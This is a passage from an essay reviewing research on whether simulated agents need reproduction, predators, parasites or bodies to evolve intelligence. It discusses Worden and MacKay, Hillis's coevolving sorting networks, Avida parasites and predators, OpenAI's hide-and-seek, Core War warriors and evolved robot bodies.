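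Worden rejects MacKay's figure for sexual populations. Worden had argued in 1995 that if each pair of parents has N offspring, a species cannot gain more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sex. Four offspring per pair would give a limit of 1 bit. He measures information by its visible effects, so a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained 1 bit.

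His main objection is that fitness is at the very least a product of the effects of genes, rather than a sum. He argues this because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are. That alone would not weaken MacKay's argument much, because ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so the fitter half would be the same individuals. The objection is much stronger where a single fault reduces fitness to zero, as with EQU, which needed 35 instructions and failed if any one was missing.

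MacKay's assumption is more reasonable for improving a brain that already works. The guppies' brain size responded quickly to selection, as one would expect if many genes each had a small, mostly additive effect. Recombination might therefore help a programmer a lot when she is refining an existing ability, but much less when she is waiting for a new one to appear.

Sex is not an advantage in every model, even for gradual improvement. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) compares sexual and asexual populations in which luck affects who gets selected. Each offspring in the sexual population has two parents drawn at random from the previous generation. The asexual population always evolves faster, and the sexual one makes no progress, on the scale the model uses, when luck plays too large a part. The paper leaves a full mathematical analysis of the sexual version for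 later, so it is unclear how general the result is.

Recombination does not require a body, however useful it is. The program can cut two genomes at the same point and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. Engineers call an evolutionary program that does this a genetic algorithm. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, by Andrews and Salzberg, extends MacKay's models to compare such algorithms with asexual search. The programmer can also switch recombination on or off, whereas most animals need a mate to recombine their genes. Recombination can fail in practice when two neural networks do the same job with differently arranged connections, because joining half of each may produce a network that does no part of that job.

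Having the program handle reproduction also raises Worden's limit. Animals have to produce every offspring that selection rejects, but a program can easily create and discard thousands of agents. Worden's formula allows about 3.3 bits per generation if the program keeps one agent in ten, and about 10 if it keeps one in a thousand. Testing a hundred times as many agents for each survivor only triples the limit.

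### Mate choice and care of the young

When a program does the recombination, the simulation leaves out the behaviour that surrounds reproduction in animals, some of which may have favoured intelligence. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that people evolved language, humour and art partly because these attracted partners. A simulation can include mate choice without giving its agents much of a body. In Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, which Taylor describes, mating is one of the few actions available to agents on a flat map. A programmer could also let disembodied agents choose partners by examining one another's answers to a problem.

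Mate choice helps a researcher only if agents choose partners for abilities she wants. They might equally come to prefer a display that is hard to produce but otherwise useless. If she already has a good test of intelligence, she can pair the highest scorers herself. Mate choice is more useful when she has no such test, because the agents' preferences can evolve along with the abilities they favor.

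Care of the young could be a more important loss. Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd proposed in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (2016) that helpless babies helped drive the evolution of human intelligence. A baby with a large brain has to be born early, while its head can still fit through the birth canal, so it is more helpless. Keeping it alive takes more intelligent parents, which favours still larger brains. In their mathematical model, this feedback can become self-reinforcing. They also found that across groups of primates, the helplessness of infants was a particularly strong predictor of adult intelligence. The correlation fits their account, but intelligence could also have come first and made long infancies possible.

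This feedback depends on a bodily constraint that a simulated agent does not have. Its offspring can have a network of any size and can begin life fully able to act. A programmer could still create the pressure by having agents keep a less capable one alive and work out what it needs. The dependent agent would have to come to harm if its carer failed, so it would have at least one of the burdens of a body, even without flesh or limbs.

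The designer of a simulation can also make agents care about their relatives without waiting for that concern to evolve. In nature, evolution shapes what animals find rewarding, and animals then learn to obtain it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) replaces the slow evolution of rewards with a reward that stands in for the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes. Agents learn to cooperate with relatives according to how many genes they share. Human full siblings share on average half their genes by descent and first cousins an eighth, so by this measure helping two siblings is worth as much as helping eight cousins.

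In two simple simulated worlds, this method produced agents that survived and reproduced their genes better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that the method is possible only in a simulation, where the designer can give the reward from outside. They still want their agents to reproduce, because they think artificial agents will develop abilities like those of animals only if they face similar problems. A programmer who does not need her agents to resemble animals can use the same kind of reward to encourage care or cooperation and copy the agents herself.

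### Childhood and teaching

A long childhood gives an animal time to learn while others feed and protect it. A simulation can provide this time simply by not counting early mistakes, as Heesom-Green and colleagues did when they gave every agent unscored practice. Computing time, which the programmer pays for, replaces the parents' work. But a longer childhood is unlikely to help unless there is enough to learn. Kozielska and Weissing's long-lived agents spent little of their lives learning because their task was so simple.

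Teaching is harder to replace, even though its immediate effect is easy to reproduce. The program can do what no animal can and copy a parent's trained network into its child, so the child starts with everything its parent learned.

Copying parents' knowledge directly into their children weakens selection for learning, because children that start out knowing the answers gain less from learning quickly. The children also never have to understand a teacher, and their parents never have to work out what a pupil has misunderstood. If those skills contribute to intelligence, the programmer needs to give agents knowledge that they can pass on only by communicating. This again requires no limbs or metabolism. Two programs could do it by exchanging messages, provided that the teacher's score depends partly on how well the pupil performs.

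### Brain growth as a by-product of reproduction

All these behaviours might favour intelligence because intelligent animals are better at them. Mauricio González-Forero has proposed a less obvious connection, in which human brains grew because their development was linked to that of reproductive tissue.

González-Forero's model builds on earlier work with Andy Gardner, *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). They modelled how a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy but gives her skills for obtaining more. They varied the mixture of challenges she faced and calculated the brain and body size that would evolve.

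The best match for modern humans came from a mixture of 60 per cent ecological challenges, such as finding food alone, 30 per cent cooperative ones, and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. Cooperation tended to reduce brain size, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills instead of using energy to grow a larger brain of their own.

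In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), González-Forero modelled the process over evolutionary time. Starting from ancestors with brains and bodies about the size of an australopithecine's, the model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. He then separated the effects of selection on each trait. Selection favoured more mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. The brain expanded because its size was genetically correlated with the number of these follicles late in development, rather than through direct selection for brain size.

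Lande's equation shows in simplified form how this can happen. Suppose the genetic covariance between brain size and follicle number is 0.5, and the selection gradient is 0.4 on follicles and zero on brain size. If brain size has a genetic variance of 1, its change per generation is

(1 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

If a programmer removed the follicles and put nothing in their place, brain size would stop increasing. If she instead selected directly for larger brains with a gradient of 0.2, brain size would increase at the same rate as before. So even if González-Forero is right about human history, a simulation without reproduction could still evolve large brains if it had another source of selection, such as an explicit score for intelligence.

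The model's conditions may matter more to a programmer than the follicles do. The genetic correlation arose only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what appeared to be cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations and people can keep learning from it. A programmer who copies isolated agents and tests them on easy problems would remove both conditions along with reproduction. She might then wrongly blame the missing reproduction when her agents fail to progress.

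One model can't establish that human brains evolved this way. It shows that the proposed process could have produced the sizes of seven species, but a different process might fit equally well. The model also predicts brain size, not intelligence, and it depends on how González-Forero defined fitness. Follicles contribute to fitness directly, whereas the brain contributes by supplying skills, which bring in the energy to grow and maintain other tissue. "No direct selection for brain size" therefore does not mean that brains were useless.

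If energy is the link, reproductive tissue may not be essential even to this mechanism. A programmer could replace it with anything that takes energy to build and adds to an agent's score in adulthood. For example, she could score agents on how much energy they have stored by the end of their lives, in a world where getting more always requires greater skill.

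## Removing predators, rivals and parasites

A programmer who copies agents herself can also leave out predators, parasites and rivals. Shulman and Bostrom would say this saves computation, since it ends contests such as those between immune systems and parasites. Biologists call these contests Red Queen races, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

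The opposite view is that opponents helped to make animals intelligent. When predators get better at hunting, their prey face a harder problem, and prey that solve it make hunting harder in turn. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described such arms races in 1979. Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that these arms races appeal to engineers because the problem gets harder as the agents get better. Nobody then has to design the graded tests that Legg wanted.

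### Armour and opponents

Much of this disagreement comes from treating physical defence and opposition as the same thing. Physical defences, such as shells and immune systems, protect an animal with tissue or chemistry. An opponent is an agent that gains when another fails, and in coevolution it also adapts. A programmer can remove either and keep the other. For example, her agents could have no armour or flesh to protect and still face rivals that exploit their mistakes.

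Stankowich and Romero (2017), in *The correlated evolution of antipredator defences and brain size in mammals*, found that lineages with stronger defences evolved smaller brains for their body size. *Brains vs Brawn* lists quills, armour and noxious sprays among these defences. The only exceptions were mammals that live in trees. Stankowich and Romero suggest that defences use energy that could have built brain tissue, and that a well-protected animal has less need to assess danger. The weaker innate immunity of large-brained guppies would fit the first explanation. A programmer could simulate armour that uses no energy, but agents that nothing can harm would still gain little by watching for danger, so she would do better to leave armour out.

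Opponents seem to have the reverse effect. According to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, fossils show that hoofed mammals in an arms race with carnivores evolved larger brains than those that were not. An analysis of 623 pairs of predator and prey fish found that their brain sizes were correlated, and that prey had relatively larger brains than their predators. These are correlations, and species with different predators also differ in many other ways. The guppy experiment in artificial streams provides more direct evidence, but larger brains helped only females survive. In a simulation, researchers can add or remove an opponent without changing anything else.

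### Test cases that evolve

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, did this with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim was to sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. People had found networks with 65 steps in 1962, 63 in 1964, and 62 and 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the record when Hillis wrote.

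Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks, scored each on a sample of sequences, and bred from the better half. He started them all with the same 32 steps, which most of the best designs share, so evolution mainly had to find the rest. The best network it produced had 65 steps.

Progress stopped because the population got stuck at local optima and the tests became too easy to separate good networks from better ones. If 100 networks take a test and 50 pass, the result ranks 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of networks. If 99 pass, it ranks only 99 pairs, and if all pass, it ranks none.

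Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each set of 10 to 20 test sequences was a "parasite", and its fitness was the number of sequences that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, so flawed designs did not stay common. The best network from these runs had 61 steps, one more than the shortest designed by a person.

The four-step improvement is the difference between the best single result of each method. Hillis writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives no figures for typical runs. He also tried varying the tests without evolving them, but does not report how well that worked. His paper therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the tests responding to the networks rather than just changing.

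### Parasites in Avida

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues tested that difference in Avida in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). Lenski and colleagues had given larger rewards for harder logic functions, but here a host could feed itself by performing any of the nine functions, and the hardest, EQU, earned no more than the easiest. Fifty populations evolved alone and fifty with parasites, all from an ancestor that could perform only NOT. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one of its functions, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

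EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The researchers measured a host's complexity as the minimum number of basic logic operations its hardest function requires, so NOT scores 1 and EQU scores 5. By this measure, hosts with parasites became more complex much faster and reached a much higher level. In another set of runs, where the ancestor could already perform EQU, average complexity fell at first in both groups. With parasites, it never dropped below about 3 and settled at a higher level than without them.

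A simple arms race cannot explain this, because a harder function gives a host no general protection. A parasite that performs the same function can infect the host, whether that function is as easy as NOT or as hard as EQU. Hosts and parasites could have alternated between two easy functions for the whole run. They did not, because individual parasites accumulated functions, often four or five, while most hosts performed only one. Zaman and colleagues call this accumulation the parasites' "memory". A host that returned to an old function would meet parasites that could still infect it. The safe functions were those that hosts had not yet used, and these were usually harder.

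To test the explanation, the researchers removed the variety of older parasites that had served as a memory. In each of 50 rounds, they picked one host that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite that could infect that host. These hosts became no more complex than those that evolved without parasites.

In two further versions, the parasites could not respond to the hosts. One froze the parasite population in the mixture it had reached halfway through an earlier run, and the other replayed the parasites' changes from an earlier run. Both produced more complex hosts than evolution without parasites, but less complex ones than coevolution. The frozen version is better evidence that the parasites' response matters, because many hosts in the replayed version spent part of the run with no opponents. Those hosts wiped out the parasites in 30 populations, compared with 12 under coevolution.

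The parasites partly replaced the graded rewards that Lenski and colleagues had used. This is encouraging for a programmer who does not know which simple abilities lead to general intelligence. But the designers let a host escape a parasite only by computing something different, so better defence usually required a harder computation. If hosts could have blocked infection with a simple password, selection would probably have favoured the password. Tierra did not reward programs for computing, and parasites there led to new ways of stealing copying code and resisting the theft. The Avida hosts also gained one hard skill each, while the parasites became versatile.

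### Predators and prey

Predators can improve abilities unrelated to escape. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) let Avida's programs move around a map and let mutation add an attack instruction to their genomes. A program that killed another became a predator. Thirty populations evolved with predators and thirty without, for about 19,500 prey generations.

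The researchers defined behavioural intelligence as the share of a prey's actions that relied on information from its senses. This share reached 9.4 per cent in populations with predators and 5.0 per cent in those without. Barriers on the map, which complicated the world but could not respond to the prey, had no detectable effect.

Prey that evolved with predators also used their senses to find food. When the researchers blinded prey to food, fitness fell by about 10 per cent in those that had evolved with predators and hardly changed in the others. The researchers then made each population compete against all 30 populations of the other kind in a world without predators. Populations that had evolved with predators won a median of 23.5 contests, and the others won a median of 7. Removing predators from this simulation would therefore have produced worse foragers.

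However, she might not need predators to avoid that loss. In the worlds without them, the program kept the population down to 700 by deleting organisms at random, whereas predators killed the prey that were worse at avoiding them. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from stricter selection on behaviour, which an experimenter could also impose by scoring the organisms.

Whether a predator favours intelligence also depends on the surroundings. Mugan and MacIver's *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020) measures when planning helps prey survive. Nothing evolves in the simulation. The prey has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to safety while a predator that averages one and a half times its speed chases it. When the prey plans, it simulates up to 5,000 future states before each move, including the predator's possible responses. When it relies on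 habit, it chooses a route that has worked before and follows it to the end.

In open grids meant to resemble midwater, planning and habit did about equally well. Prey survived more often if they could see further, but the successful routes were so alike that a memorised one was good enough. The researchers then tried 200 grids with varying numbers of obstacles. Planning had a clear advantage in moderately cluttered grids, where cover alternates with open ground as it does in savanna, but no significant advantage in nearly empty or very crowded ones. Even in the grids with the greatest variety of successful routes, planners that could see at most five cells ahead did no better than habit-driven prey with full sight.

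This comparison favors planning. A prey following a habit could not change course even with the predator in front of it, while the planner had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A prey that reacted to what it saw might have come much closer to the planner's performance. Even so, putting a predator in an empty arena is unlikely to produce planning, because a fixed routine works as well there.

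### Hide-and-seek

In 2019 OpenAI showed how many new problems two competing teams could create for each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned by trial and error, without evolution. After a preparation period, the hiders gained a point for each time step in which all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' points were the reverse. No rule rewarded either team for using the objects. Six strategies appeared in turn:

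1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
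6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

Agents could ride a box only because the simulator let them move without touching the ground, a loophole like those that Lehman and colleagues collected. The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, and they thought the game would probably produce no more after the sixth.

They then gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared their performance with that of untrained agents and agents trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, finding the right order in which to lock several boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the explorers at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. The fifth task was to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder. Although the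 hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in millions of games, they learned this task slightly more slowly than untrained agents and ended up no better at it.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but not their skills, which were too specific to the game. A long series of strategies and counter-strategies may therefore add little to general ability. Wagner's prey reused more of what they had evolved, perhaps because noticing food and noticing a predator require much the same behaviour.

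### How coevolution fails

Opponents can also keep adapting to each other without lasting progress. In an example from Simione and Nolfi, predators use strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators respond with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the prey return to B and the predators return to A. Each switch helped against the current opponent, yet both sides are back where they started. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, report that strategies with several dimensions can be enough to cause such cycles.

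Researchers can't detect a cycle from the agents' scores, because each side's score depends on how well the other performs. If a predator catches half its prey in every generation, both may be improving at the same rate, or neither may be improving. Researchers have to test agents against opponents from other generations or other runs.

Progress can also stop when one side gets too far ahead. If all the networks fail a test, or all pass it, the results can't be used to select the better ones, a problem known as loss of gradient. *DXNN Platform* (2010) describes a mild case with simulated animals. When predators learned to hunt early, they ate the prey before the program could properly evaluate how well the prey gathered plants, so the prey took longer to learn to feed. Both sides eventually became competent. An engineer can reduce the risk by giving test-makers the highest score when about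 half the solvers pass, so that impossible tests do not spread.

Specialisation is harder to prevent. Agents evolve to beat the rivals they currently face and may become worse against others. One remedy is to keep an archive of past champions and make each new agent play them all. But Simione and Nolfi describe earlier experiments with predator and prey robots in which this improved performance against the archive but produced less effective robots than coevolution without an archive.

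Their own remedy was to test robots against opponents they had not trained against, much as machine-learning researchers hold back data to check whether a system has merely memorised its training examples. They evolved simulated predator and prey robots in two populations of 80. Ten robots from one population evolved for 100 generations against ten varied opponents from the other. The program then ranked the evolved robots and the original 80 by their performance against all 80 opponents, including the 70 left out of that round of training, and kept the best 80.

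The researchers ran this method and ordinary coevolution five times each, for 150,000 generations. Under ordinary coevolution, robots kept changing for the whole run but did not become significantly better against either earlier or later opponents. With the held-back opponents, predators improved significantly against final-generation prey until about generation 80,000, and prey improved against final-generation predators until about generation 120,000.

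### Facing opponents they had never met

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Sakana AI and MIT, tested generalisation more directly, using opponents that people had written. It evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a block of memory and try to make one another crash. Any warrior can overwrite any instruction, including its own. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors, and a simulator determined which versions survived.

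The score rewards both staying alive and eliminating others. In a fight between two warriors, the program spreads 2 points evenly over the fight and divides them among the warriors still running. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points, and the survivor gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

The researchers first evolved a separate warrior to beat each of 294 fixed, human-written warriors. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors. The language model's knowledge of the game does not explain this, since a warrior it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7 per cent on average. But a typical specialist beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent, so most did poorly against opponents other than their target.

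In the Red Queen version, each round evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers ran this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against human-written warriors not used in training. On average, the share that the champions beat or drew with rose over the rounds. One warrior that the researchers single out beat about 80 per cent of the human-written ones. Champions from separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour, although their code remained just as varied. Warriors that ran many copies of their process at once tended to do best, presumably because an opponent has to stop every copy.

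Champions that faced up to ten predecessors formed 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than champions that faced only the latest one. But warriors became more general in both cases, so fewer cycles cannot fully explain why they did. Archives did not cause the trouble here that they caused for the robots, possibly because the search deliberately preserved warriors that behaved differently from one another. When the researchers turned that feature off, evolution within each round produced weaker warriors.

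The warriors generalised to new opponents in the same game. Kumar and colleagues did not test them on other problems, so the experiment does not show that the warriors became more intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense.

### Replacing the predator

Losing had very different consequences in these experiments.

| Agents | What a loser lost | Opponent | Performance beyond training |
|---|---|---|---|
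| Hillis's networks | Only its chance to breed | Evolving test cases | A shorter network for a general sorting task |
| Avida hosts of Zaman and colleagues | 80 per cent of its processor time | Evolving parasites | Not tested on other tasks |
| Avida prey of Wagner and colleagues | Its life, or a tenth of its stored food if an attack failed | Evolving predators | Better foraging where there were no predators |
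| Prey of Mugan and MacIver | Its life, which ended the trial | A predator with fixed rules | Not tested |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Points | A learning team | Slight gains on three of five tasks |
| Robots of Simione and Nolfi | Points, according to how soon the predator caught the prey | Evolving robots | Better against unfamiliar robots |
| Core War warriors | Its running processes, and therefore points | Earlier champions | Better against unfamiliar warriors |

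Only Wagner's prey risked something close to bodily injury while they were evolving, and they show the clearest transfer to a different task. But the danger may not have caused that transfer, because no experiment kept the opponent the same and changed only the consequences of losing. Hillis's networks and Simione and Nolfi's robots improved even though losing affected only a score.

Killing the loser also has disadvantages. It leaves less time for the benefits of learning to outweigh its drawbacks, and it can shrink the population in which new abilities might appear. In the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, for example, weaker attacks led to larger populations. If the loser only loses points, it can play again, and the programmer can still prevent it from reproducing.

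She could therefore replace predators with self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that this gives each agent opponents of suitable skill. Kumar and colleagues credit self-play with some of the largest advances in game-playing AI, including those in backgammon, Go and chess. They also describe a more general arrangement in which one agent generates the environment and another has to cope with it. Hillis's evolving test cases are a simple example that doesn't require bodies or fighting.

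The narrow range of problems is a greater obstacle than the lack of danger. Hillis's parasites could provide only sorting problems, and the hide-and-seek teams could challenge each other only with boxes, ramps and walls. To replace predators in the evolution of general intelligence, a test generator would have to produce many kinds of problem and keep them difficult but solvable. The programmer would also need to reserve some kinds of problem for testing, to tell whether the agents were becoming more intelligent or only better at solving the generator's problems.

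## What bodies and senses add in simulated worlds

Even without ageing, breeding or predators, a simulated creature may still have limbs to control and senses to guide them. Researchers have evolved such creatures since 1994, when Sims used genetic algorithms to produce both the bodies and the neural controllers of animals that could swim, walk, jump or follow a target (*Evolving virtual creatures*). Agents need practice to control limbs, so a programmer who wants intelligence should keep the limbs only if they help the agents develop it.

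### Bodies that make learning easier

In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, only the body evolves. Mutations can add, remove or reshape limbs, and can change how a joint bends and how its motor drives it. The left and right sides stay symmetrical, which makes balancing easier. Every walker starts with the same kind of untrained network and the same learning method, so evolution can produce a body that is easier to learn to use, but not a better learner.

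The researchers also greatly simplified perception for the walkers. A walker senses its joint angles, its speed and what its limbs touch. The simulator supplies a map of the ground's height and the position of any object that matters, so the walker doesn't have to recognise a hill or a box in a camera image.

The walkers evolved in three environments. On flat ground, they had to travel as far as possible in one direction. On rough ground, they had the same goal but had to cross hills, steps and rubble, rearranged for every attempt. In the third and hardest environment, they had to cross rough ground and push a small box to a target. A typical run lasted about ten generations and trained 4,000 bodies. Average fitness roughly tripled in the first two environments and doubled in the third. Some walkers on flat ground moved by repeatedly falling forward. Those that pushed boxes evolved pincer-like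 arms that reached ahead of them.

The eight test tasks required the best bodies to run back and forth, reach a random spot, weave through obstacles, explore an arena, escape from a bumpy bowl, climb a slope, push a box up a slope, and move a ball to a target. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from rough ground did better than those from flat ground on five of the six tasks without objects, and about equally well on the two tasks with objects. With a fifth of the practice, bodies from both harder environments did better than the flat-ground bodies on every task.

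Gupta and colleagues conclude that more complex environments produce more intelligent bodies, meaning bodies that help an agent learn new tasks better and faster. The result fits that definition, but the harder environments also had more in common with the tests. Agents that evolved on flat ground only had to walk straight ahead. Those that evolved pushing a box to a target had to steer and handle an object, and several of the tests require one or both. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having evolved for similar tasks rather than from a body that suits new tasks in general.

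### The Baldwin effect

More than a century ago, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested how learning could guide evolution without parents passing on what they had learned. An animal that is slow to learn to walk may die before it can walk. Genes that speed up the learning will spread, so later generations learn the behaviour earlier in life, and it may eventually become instinctive.

Gupta and colleagues found something similar in their walkers. They measured how much practice later walkers needed to reach a fitness level that only the top quarter of the starting population had reached. Among the ancestors of the 100 best walkers, the time needed halved within ten generations. In one line of descent, the eighth-generation walker finished training with twice the fitness of its first-generation ancestor, and it matched the ancestor's final fitness in a fifth of the time. The descendants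 inherited only better bodies, and no behaviour became instinctive, because each walker still began with a random controller.

However, a body can reach a fixed standard sooner for two reasons. It may take less practice to approach its own limit, or its limit may simply be higher. Suppose that performance after t steps of practice is

performance = A(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where A is the limit and τ sets how quickly the walker approaches it. Training lasts for 5τ, by which time a walker has reached over 99 per cent of its limit. If a descendant has twice its ancestor's A and exactly the same τ, it will match the ancestor's final performance after about 14 per cent of the training time. That is even sooner than in the researchers' example, although this descendant approaches its own limit no faster. The higher limit could therefore account for much of the effect.

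*Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) reports that cutting practice short favours bodies that learn quickly at first over bodies that would eventually perform better. Gupta and colleagues scored walkers only at the end of training, when most had stopped improving, so this bias was probably small in their experiment. Shortening the practice to save computing time would increase the bias.

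The researchers suggest that walkers improved because their bodies became more stable and wasted less energy. To measure stability, they left each body uncontrolled for 400 steps and checked whether its head stayed above half its starting height. More bodies passed as evolution went on, and energy-efficient bodies scored higher and learned sooner. These are correlations, though a body that stays upright by itself needs less control. Stability also helped directly, because the simulator ended an attempt as soon as a walker fell.

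Every agent in this experiment had a body, and every test required movement. The experiment can show that some bodies make movement easier to learn, but not that an agent needs a body to become generally intelligent. An agent without limbs would never have to learn to move, which is the problem the better bodies helped to solve.

### Evolving a body and its controller together

Training every walker from scratch takes a lot of computation, so a programmer might instead let the controller evolve along with the body. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2016) found in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures* that the body then stops improving very early. They evolved soft robots built from small cubes, up to seven along each side. Some cubes were muscles that swelled and shrank rhythmically. One part of the genome set where the cubes went, and another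 set the muscles' timing.

Each run lasted 5,000 generations. To see when changes to the body stopped mattering, the researchers froze the body at different points and let only the controller evolve from then on. Freezing the body after 25 generations did not significantly reduce final fitness, but freezing the controller after 100 generations did. On average across 30 runs, the final body appeared at generation 558 and the final controller at generation 2,926.

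Cheney and colleagues think this happens because a change to the body "scrambles" the controller. If a mutation lengthens a robot's leg, the controller's old timing may make the robot stumble, even if the longer leg would be better with new timing. The robot's score falls, and selection removes it before its descendants can adapt. A change to the controller doesn't cause this problem, because the body still responds to commands as before.

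These robots were especially vulnerable to changes in shape because they had no senses to help them adjust. Soft robots may also be able to cross flat ground in almost any shape, which would make the body matter less. The researchers partly answered this objection by rewarding robots for using fewer muscles. More specialised bodies evolved, but they still stopped changing early in evolution. But the difference between body and controller disappeared when the researchers allowed muscles only two timings.

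Later work shows how often evolving body and controller together can miss good bodies. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) used flat robots that fit in a three-by-three grid. They evolved a controller for each of the 1,305,840 workable bodies to estimate how well it could perform. Then they ran three common evolutionary algorithms 100 times each, evolving body and controller together. Even by a generous definition, the algorithms found a near-optimal robot in only 17, 22 and 13 of their 100 runs. Many runs ended with a body that could have been improved by changing a single square.

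The map also showed that all three algorithms regularly discarded new bodies with more potential than the ones they kept, because the new bodies came with controllers suited to their parents' bodies. When the researchers evolved bodies alone and scored each one by its estimated potential, the search consistently found near-optimal bodies. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) had already found the same pattern with two sets of possible bodies and two environments. In practice, a programmer doesn't know a body's potential in advance, and making the map took over a million separate searches.

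This may favour Legg's proposal that the programmer build the body and let evolution work only on intelligence, but Mertan and Cheney also found a possible benefit of evolving bodies and controllers together. For two of the five best bodies, controllers that evolved for that body alone got stuck well below the best result from joint evolution. The successful controllers had passed through a series of different bodies, which may have helped them escape local optima. The comparison was uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared the best results from 300 joint runs with ten runs per body that each used half the computing power.

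Letting each robot practise before scoring it should reduce the scrambling problem, since a new body then gets a controller that fits. In *More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2024) tested whether this is worth the extra trials. They evolved robots made of bricks and hinges and gave each one 1, 30 or 50 attempts to find good control settings. With 100,000 trials in total, evolution could try 100,000 bodies once each or 2,000 bodies 50 times each.

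On flat ground, robots that practised and robots that didn't ended up about equal. On ground with a 35-centimetre hill every two metres, the robots that practised went significantly farther. This suggests that lifetime learning helps only when the environment is hard enough, but the robots without practice were severely handicapped because they received random control settings at every trial and could not inherit good ones. De Bruin and colleagues say that evolving those settings might have made these robots much better, so the experiment doesn't show that hills require learning.

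### Does a good body replace a good brain?

If a good body makes control easier, evolving one might weaken selection for a capable brain, as armour seems to do in mammals. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) studied this with simulated agents that had to steer around a racetrack without touching the walls. Each agent had a round body, a small tail and two wall sensors. They measured how much of the agent's behaviour came from its body interacting with the track, and how much its controller combined information from different sources.

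Agents given an accurate model of how their movements would change what they sensed needed almost no help from a complex controller. Other agents had to learn the model, and their controllers combined a lot of information at first. The controllers combined less once the agents had learned to use their bodies well, but those of unsuccessful agents went on combining a lot.

Langer and Ay then cut the link between the two parts of the controller, so that neither could use information from the other. Most of these agents barely learned the task. The few that did learn it combined the information in the part that predicted what they would sense next. Similarly, a child learning to ride a bicycle has to discover that it is steadier when it goes faster before she can rely on the bicycle's own stability.

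So a good body can simplify a skill without making it simple to acquire. But the experiment was tiny. Its controller had only two parts, each either on or off, so "complex" here means little more than "connected". The practical lesson for programmers is to keep changing the tasks, because once an agent with a suitable body has mastered one task, it may no longer need much of its brain.

### Foragers with senses but hardly any body

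The walkers all had the same kinds of senses, so comparing them can't show what senses contribute. Bejjani and colleagues gave their foragers different senses and kept the rest of the agent almost unchanged. Like the agents in JaxLife, the foragers have no limbs, but they still get hungry and thirsty, age and reproduce, and in some worlds they also face attacks.

All the foragers sense their own age, health and supplies, and the resources in the square they occupy. Some also have a compass showing which way they are facing, and some of those can see the squares around them. None has any memory, so a forager can't recall where it found water a few steps ago.

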